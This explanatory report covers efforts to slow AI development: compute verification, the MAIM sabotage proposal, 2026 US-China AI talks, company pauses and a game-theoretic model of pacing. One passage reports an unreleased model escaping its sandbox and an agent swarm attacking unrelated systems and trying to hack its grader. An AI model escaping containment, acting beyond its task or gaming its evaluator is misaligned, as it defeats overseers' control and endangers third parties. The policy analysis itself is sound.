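Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to check. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The largest data centres use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. A treaty could require countries to register advanced chips, let inspectors count them, and report large training runs.

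Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. The same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Finding out which would require access to its records or monitoring devices on the chips, and companies and armies would be reluctant to allow either. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules because Chinese firms were using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

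Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed. If building a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today and the number halved every year, it would take about 3,000 in five years. Treaty inspectors who checked only giant data centres would gradually become less able to detect such projects. A finished model is a computer file, which is far easier to hide or steal than a warhead.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that inspectors could also make both sides cut corners on safety if they reveal how close a rival is to finishing. The model covers teams that are already racing, whereas a country in a stag hunt needs to know whether its rival is racing at all. Inspectors could try to tell it that without revealing the rival's progress, by reporting only whether each country has kept within the agreed limits.

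Abraham and colleagues think cooperation depends on such checks, because in all their games a country wants to accelerate if it thinks its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would also have to be very strong, and found few concrete proposals for it beyond severe economic sanctions.

### Threatening to sabotage the winner

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain each other without a treaty, through what they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A country that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would disrupt the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing the rival's data centres. Since each side would expect this, neither would try to build superintelligence.

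Under the proposal, countries would retaliate before a rival's project is finished, which answers Ash's point that nobody can retaliate against a finished superintelligence. The proposal also reduces the need for trust, because a country that could reliably stop its rival would lose little by holding back, even if the rival cheated.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the threat of sabotage might gain time, but doubt that it would last. Sabotage can stop a giant data centre but not the spread of better algorithms and chips, which may eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. They also point out that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, well-aimed damage, even in wars between capable states. If companies and governments protect their projects well, missiles will be the only way left to sabotage them.

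This reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, in which both countries can be safer when their missiles are hard to destroy. Under MAIM, a well-protected data centre is dangerous, because a rival that can't sabotage it quietly must either let the project go ahead or start a war. Each country also has an obvious reason to protect its own data centres.

A government might also misjudge the situation and attack because it wrongly believed a data centre was training the decisive model. Or it might ignore a threat because it didn't believe superintelligence was possible, or didn't realise its rival thought it was. Nuclear states agree on what a missile launch is, but nobody has defined when an AI project would justify an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater.

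Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in May, they agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In Washington in September, they announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, so the name doesn't show that the dialogue will focus on superintelligence. The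 name in the Chinese text is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

A channel for AI incidents could prevent the United States or China from mistaking an accident for an attack, but An ninh Thủ đô reported that the two governments hadn't explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it. Trump said after the September talks that the United States would not slow down, and that he saw no reason to share its advances with China while the United States was so far ahead. Xi told him at the White House that AI should be "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

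Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both countries wanted moderate safety regulations, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check it.

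Human control over major military operations is a promising subject for an agreement, since neither government has much to gain from a war that a machine starts by mistake. Such an agreement is also compatible with a race, and Bessent treated it as separate from competition. He said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". These statements fit a government that puts W high and *p* low, which would place it in a prisoner's dilemma or in deadlock.

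The Chinese position is harder to interpret. Xi urged Trump to work with him to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He may fear losing control of AI, in which case China could be in a stag hunt, waiting for reassurance. But a country that is behind would also benefit from persuading the country in the lead to slow down, whatever it thought about the danger. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be better evidence than a speech, because a government that planned to use the slowdown to catch up in secret would be much less willing to make it.

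## Attempts to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

Governments have promised each other little more than talks about AI. Most of the pressure to slow its development has come from campaigners, researchers and, since the summer of 2026, the companies that build it.

### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules. It called for governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and in July Musk launched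 xAI, his own AI company.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of that time were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive anyone in a serious way, so safety researchers could have learned little from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

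In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter and stronger statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The proposed ban had no fixed end date, whereas the 2023 letter would have let laboratories resume after six months regardless of what they had learned. The leading companies continued their work despite the statement.

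By July 2026, employees of leading AI companies were urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists 1,386 of these employees as signatories of a letter making this request, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories did not ask for a halt on any particular date.

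Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in the same month an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The episode became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

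That was one of two reasons he gave in September for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which he thinks had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two for safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability. His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check what it is doing.
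2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk replied "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's worry about AI that builds AI, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

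President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he announced a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. It asks companies to set up internal controls, a team to test those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

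On 30 November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to call for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves itself and rules to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, except in safety work. Within hours, OpenAI published a proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

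### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI began slowing some of its work before Amodei's first essay. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities as the causes. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

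Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and that it says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help develop later models. Smaller experiments continue, which will make up for part of the delay (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)).

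These pauses are better evidence of willingness to slow down than the endorsements were, because they involved a sacrifice. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But each pause covered only part of the company's work, most were planned to last weeks, and the company decided when to resume.

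Rivals did not obviously follow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), although Hassabis had backed the September call. Google may have met the same safety standard sooner rather than cut corners, but outsiders, including competitors, can't easily tell. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

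### Rivals, courts, investors and suspicion

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are usually a few months apart at most and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would erase half of a company's three-month lead if its rivals kept going.

The obvious remedy is for all the companies to slow down together. Altman discussed a coordinated pause with staff in September, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that rivals might not agree. A coordinated pause could also be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less. A company may delay its own product, but four companies that agree to delay theirs look much like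 a cartel, even if their motive is safety.

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. If a court accepted this, companies would find it risky even to announce that they would slow down if others did, although such announcements are one of the few ways they can reassure each other.

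A law that bound every company would avoid the antitrust problem and restrain any company that refused to slow down. Amodei thinks voluntary standards cannot restrain such a company, and that a single careless company could endanger everyone. But Trump still favours rapid development, and his accord leaves any binding rules for later. China's government is suspicious of Amodei's plan. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while the United States slows down, which makes cooperation less attractive to Beijing.

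Investors are a less certain obstacle. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic and xAI were calling for restraint while raising money to expand. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November. Buyers had known for two months that Amodei wanted the industry to slow down and evidently weren't deterred, though they may have doubted that it would slow down much.

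Some people read his September essay as advertising for the share sale, because anyone who warns that a product is dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful. Advertising is a weaker explanation for the delay he announced in November, because the sale was over by then and the delay had a real cost.

Others suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said that regulation designed for laboratories with many lawyers would let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out. He also asked who would supervise the officials who could stop a model.

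Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at the frontier, which partly answers this objection. The waiting period might even help challengers, because it would delay the use of models that move the frontier while companies that were catching up carried on. Audits and licences, however, cost about the same for a large company as for a small one, so they are a heavier burden on a start-up that is about to reach the frontier. A company that would profit from a rule may still be right about the danger, but its financial interest is a good reason to let somebody else write the details.

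### When two profit-seeking firms will hold back

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, ask whether companies might pace themselves without government intervention. They assume that companies care only about profit.

In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Once it passes that level, a disaster may happen at any moment, at a rate λ called the hazard, and would end both firms' profits for good. Pacing means advancing at exactly speed *g*.

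A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If two equal firms both race, their profits therefore grow at α − β. If both pace, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but without risk. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. With a constant hazard, the two options are worth, in multiples of current yearly profit,

pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)),

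racing: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that firms give up by pacing. Patience doesn't affect this cut-off when the hazard is constant, because *r* appears in the same way on both sides.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3. Dividing every rate except *g* by ten makes them easier to read as yearly rates. Profits then grow at 10 per cent a year if both firms race and 5 per cent if both pace, and the cut-off is a hazard of 5 per cent a year.

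| Hazard a year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 4.5 | 4.0 | Racing |
| **8%** | 3.6 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| **15%** | 2.9 | 4.0 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 2 per cent, both firms would rather race, so the game is a deadlock. At 8 per cent, both prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too, so the game is much like a stag hunt. Racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 10 per cent here. A firm that is slightly ahead then gains by keeping to the safe speed until its rival catches up, even if it expects the rival to go on racing afterwards. It gives up growth of 10 per cent a year for that period but avoids a larger hazard.

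When the hazard is in the middle range, a firm may lose little by testing a rival's intentions. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival never slows, the leader ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. The hazard in that example is close to the upper cut-off, where a firm loses least by being cautious.

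### Fast growth, late starts and secret models

The result is less encouraging for a fast-growing industry. Suppose the original values, α = 2 and β = 1, are yearly rates. Two racing firms then multiply their profits by about 2.7 every year, and the cut-off is a hazard of 0.5, or a 39 per cent chance of disaster each year. Few people who work on AI think the danger is anywhere near that high. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe spread evenly over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, which is too low for pacing even in the slower example.

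But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the people a disaster would kill, they would slow down at a much lower hazard. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work when this model might predict a race, perhaps because their leaders care about those people, or because they fear regulation and bad publicity.

The firms in the table also start at the edge of safety. Firms already past it remain exposed to the danger during a pause until safety catches up. At a hazard of 8 per cent, two equal firms will wait only if safety catches up within about a year. At 15 per cent, the limit is about 2.3 years. The longer firms put off a pause, the harder it therefore is to sustain, which is a problem if Amodei is right that capabilities have already outrun safety.

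Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms that match its pace give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cut-off in the slower example falls from 5 to 2 per cent. *g* is fixed in the model, but companies can raise it by moving staff to safety work, as Anthropic has done.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In another version, rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. With the same yearly rates and a hazard of 6 per cent, pacing lasts only if rivals see each other's progress within about ten months. At 8 per cent, the delay can be as long as about three and a half years.

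Withholding models from the public, as Musk suggested, would lengthen this delay and make pacing harder to sustain. Embedded evaluators could shorten it by reporting on models that are still inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms themselves can benefit from this openness, because each can slow down without fearing a surprise from the others.

This version also assumes that a model creates no danger until a firm deploys it. The model in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased, so secrecy is probably more dangerous than the calculation suggests.

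### An experiment with racing players

Real people may not calculate like this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

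Every unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk, for a player who always chose the unsafe option, was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. They also predicted that people who disliked risk in a separate test would choose the unsafe option less often, and the results did not support this either.

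The clearest of the other patterns was that players tended to copy their rival. In the most detailed analyses, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were almost twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

The second pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this result was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. It did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice. The researchers had not planned the analyses behind either pattern in advance, and they did not randomly assign players to fall behind.

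The risk in this experiment was private, so a reckless player endangered only their own winnings. In a shared catastrophe, a careful player can lose everything because of a rival's recklessness. This could make people more careful, because more is at stake, or less careful, because their own caution protects them less. The experiment can't show which. In the €120 game, where everyone shared the loss, groups paid much more when the risk was high.

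If companies copy each other as these players did, visible restraint may spread. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators soon after Anthropic did. But admitting evaluators is a fairly small concession, and no rival is known to have responded to Anthropic's six-week delay by delaying too.

### How much slowing is enough

Climate negotiators disagree about who should cut emissions, but they have an estimate of how much the world must cut to meet a given temperature goal. AI companies and governments have no comparable estimate of how much to slow development. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. Amodei has mentioned an extra year or two, waits of 60 to 90 days between generations, and 14 days at his own company. None of these figures comes from a calculation of how long it takes to make a model safe.

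Delaying AI development also has a less certain effect than cutting carbon emissions. Emitting a tonne less carbon dioxide reduces warming whatever else happens, but a six-week delay in training a model reduces the danger only if researchers use the time to find and fix something.

Amodei would therefore stop a model from going ahead if it passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified government agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei doesn't propose values for them.

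OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether a model would deceive its developers. OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests and thinks the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

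An agreed threshold would give companies a standard to check each other against. It would not remove the uncertainty that caused cooperation to fail in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, because nobody would know whether the agency had set the threshold in the right place.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, that authoritarian states must not develop such AI first, and that delay also harms people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

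In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that care will be enough. He supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks companies could satisfy the rules on paper, and says evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause if China and every other relevant party joined it, since a refusal would mean that his objection to a pause is not mainly about China.

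Fudenberg and Koh's model helps to show where people disagree. Those who want to keep going at full speed think λ is small, or that officials with the power to stop AI would be a greater danger. Amodei thinks λ is large enough to worry about and that safety research can advance, so *g* is well above zero. Supporters of a permanent ban in effect put *g* at zero for superintelligence, since they don't expect research to make it controllable. The safe speed is then also zero, so pacing development would mean stopping it.

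If they are right, companies are even less likely to stop voluntarily. In the slower example, setting *g* to zero doubles the hazard at which profit-seeking firms would prefer to stop, from 5 to 10 per cent a year, because they would give up all their growth instead of half. A ban would therefore depend even more on government enforcement than pacing does.
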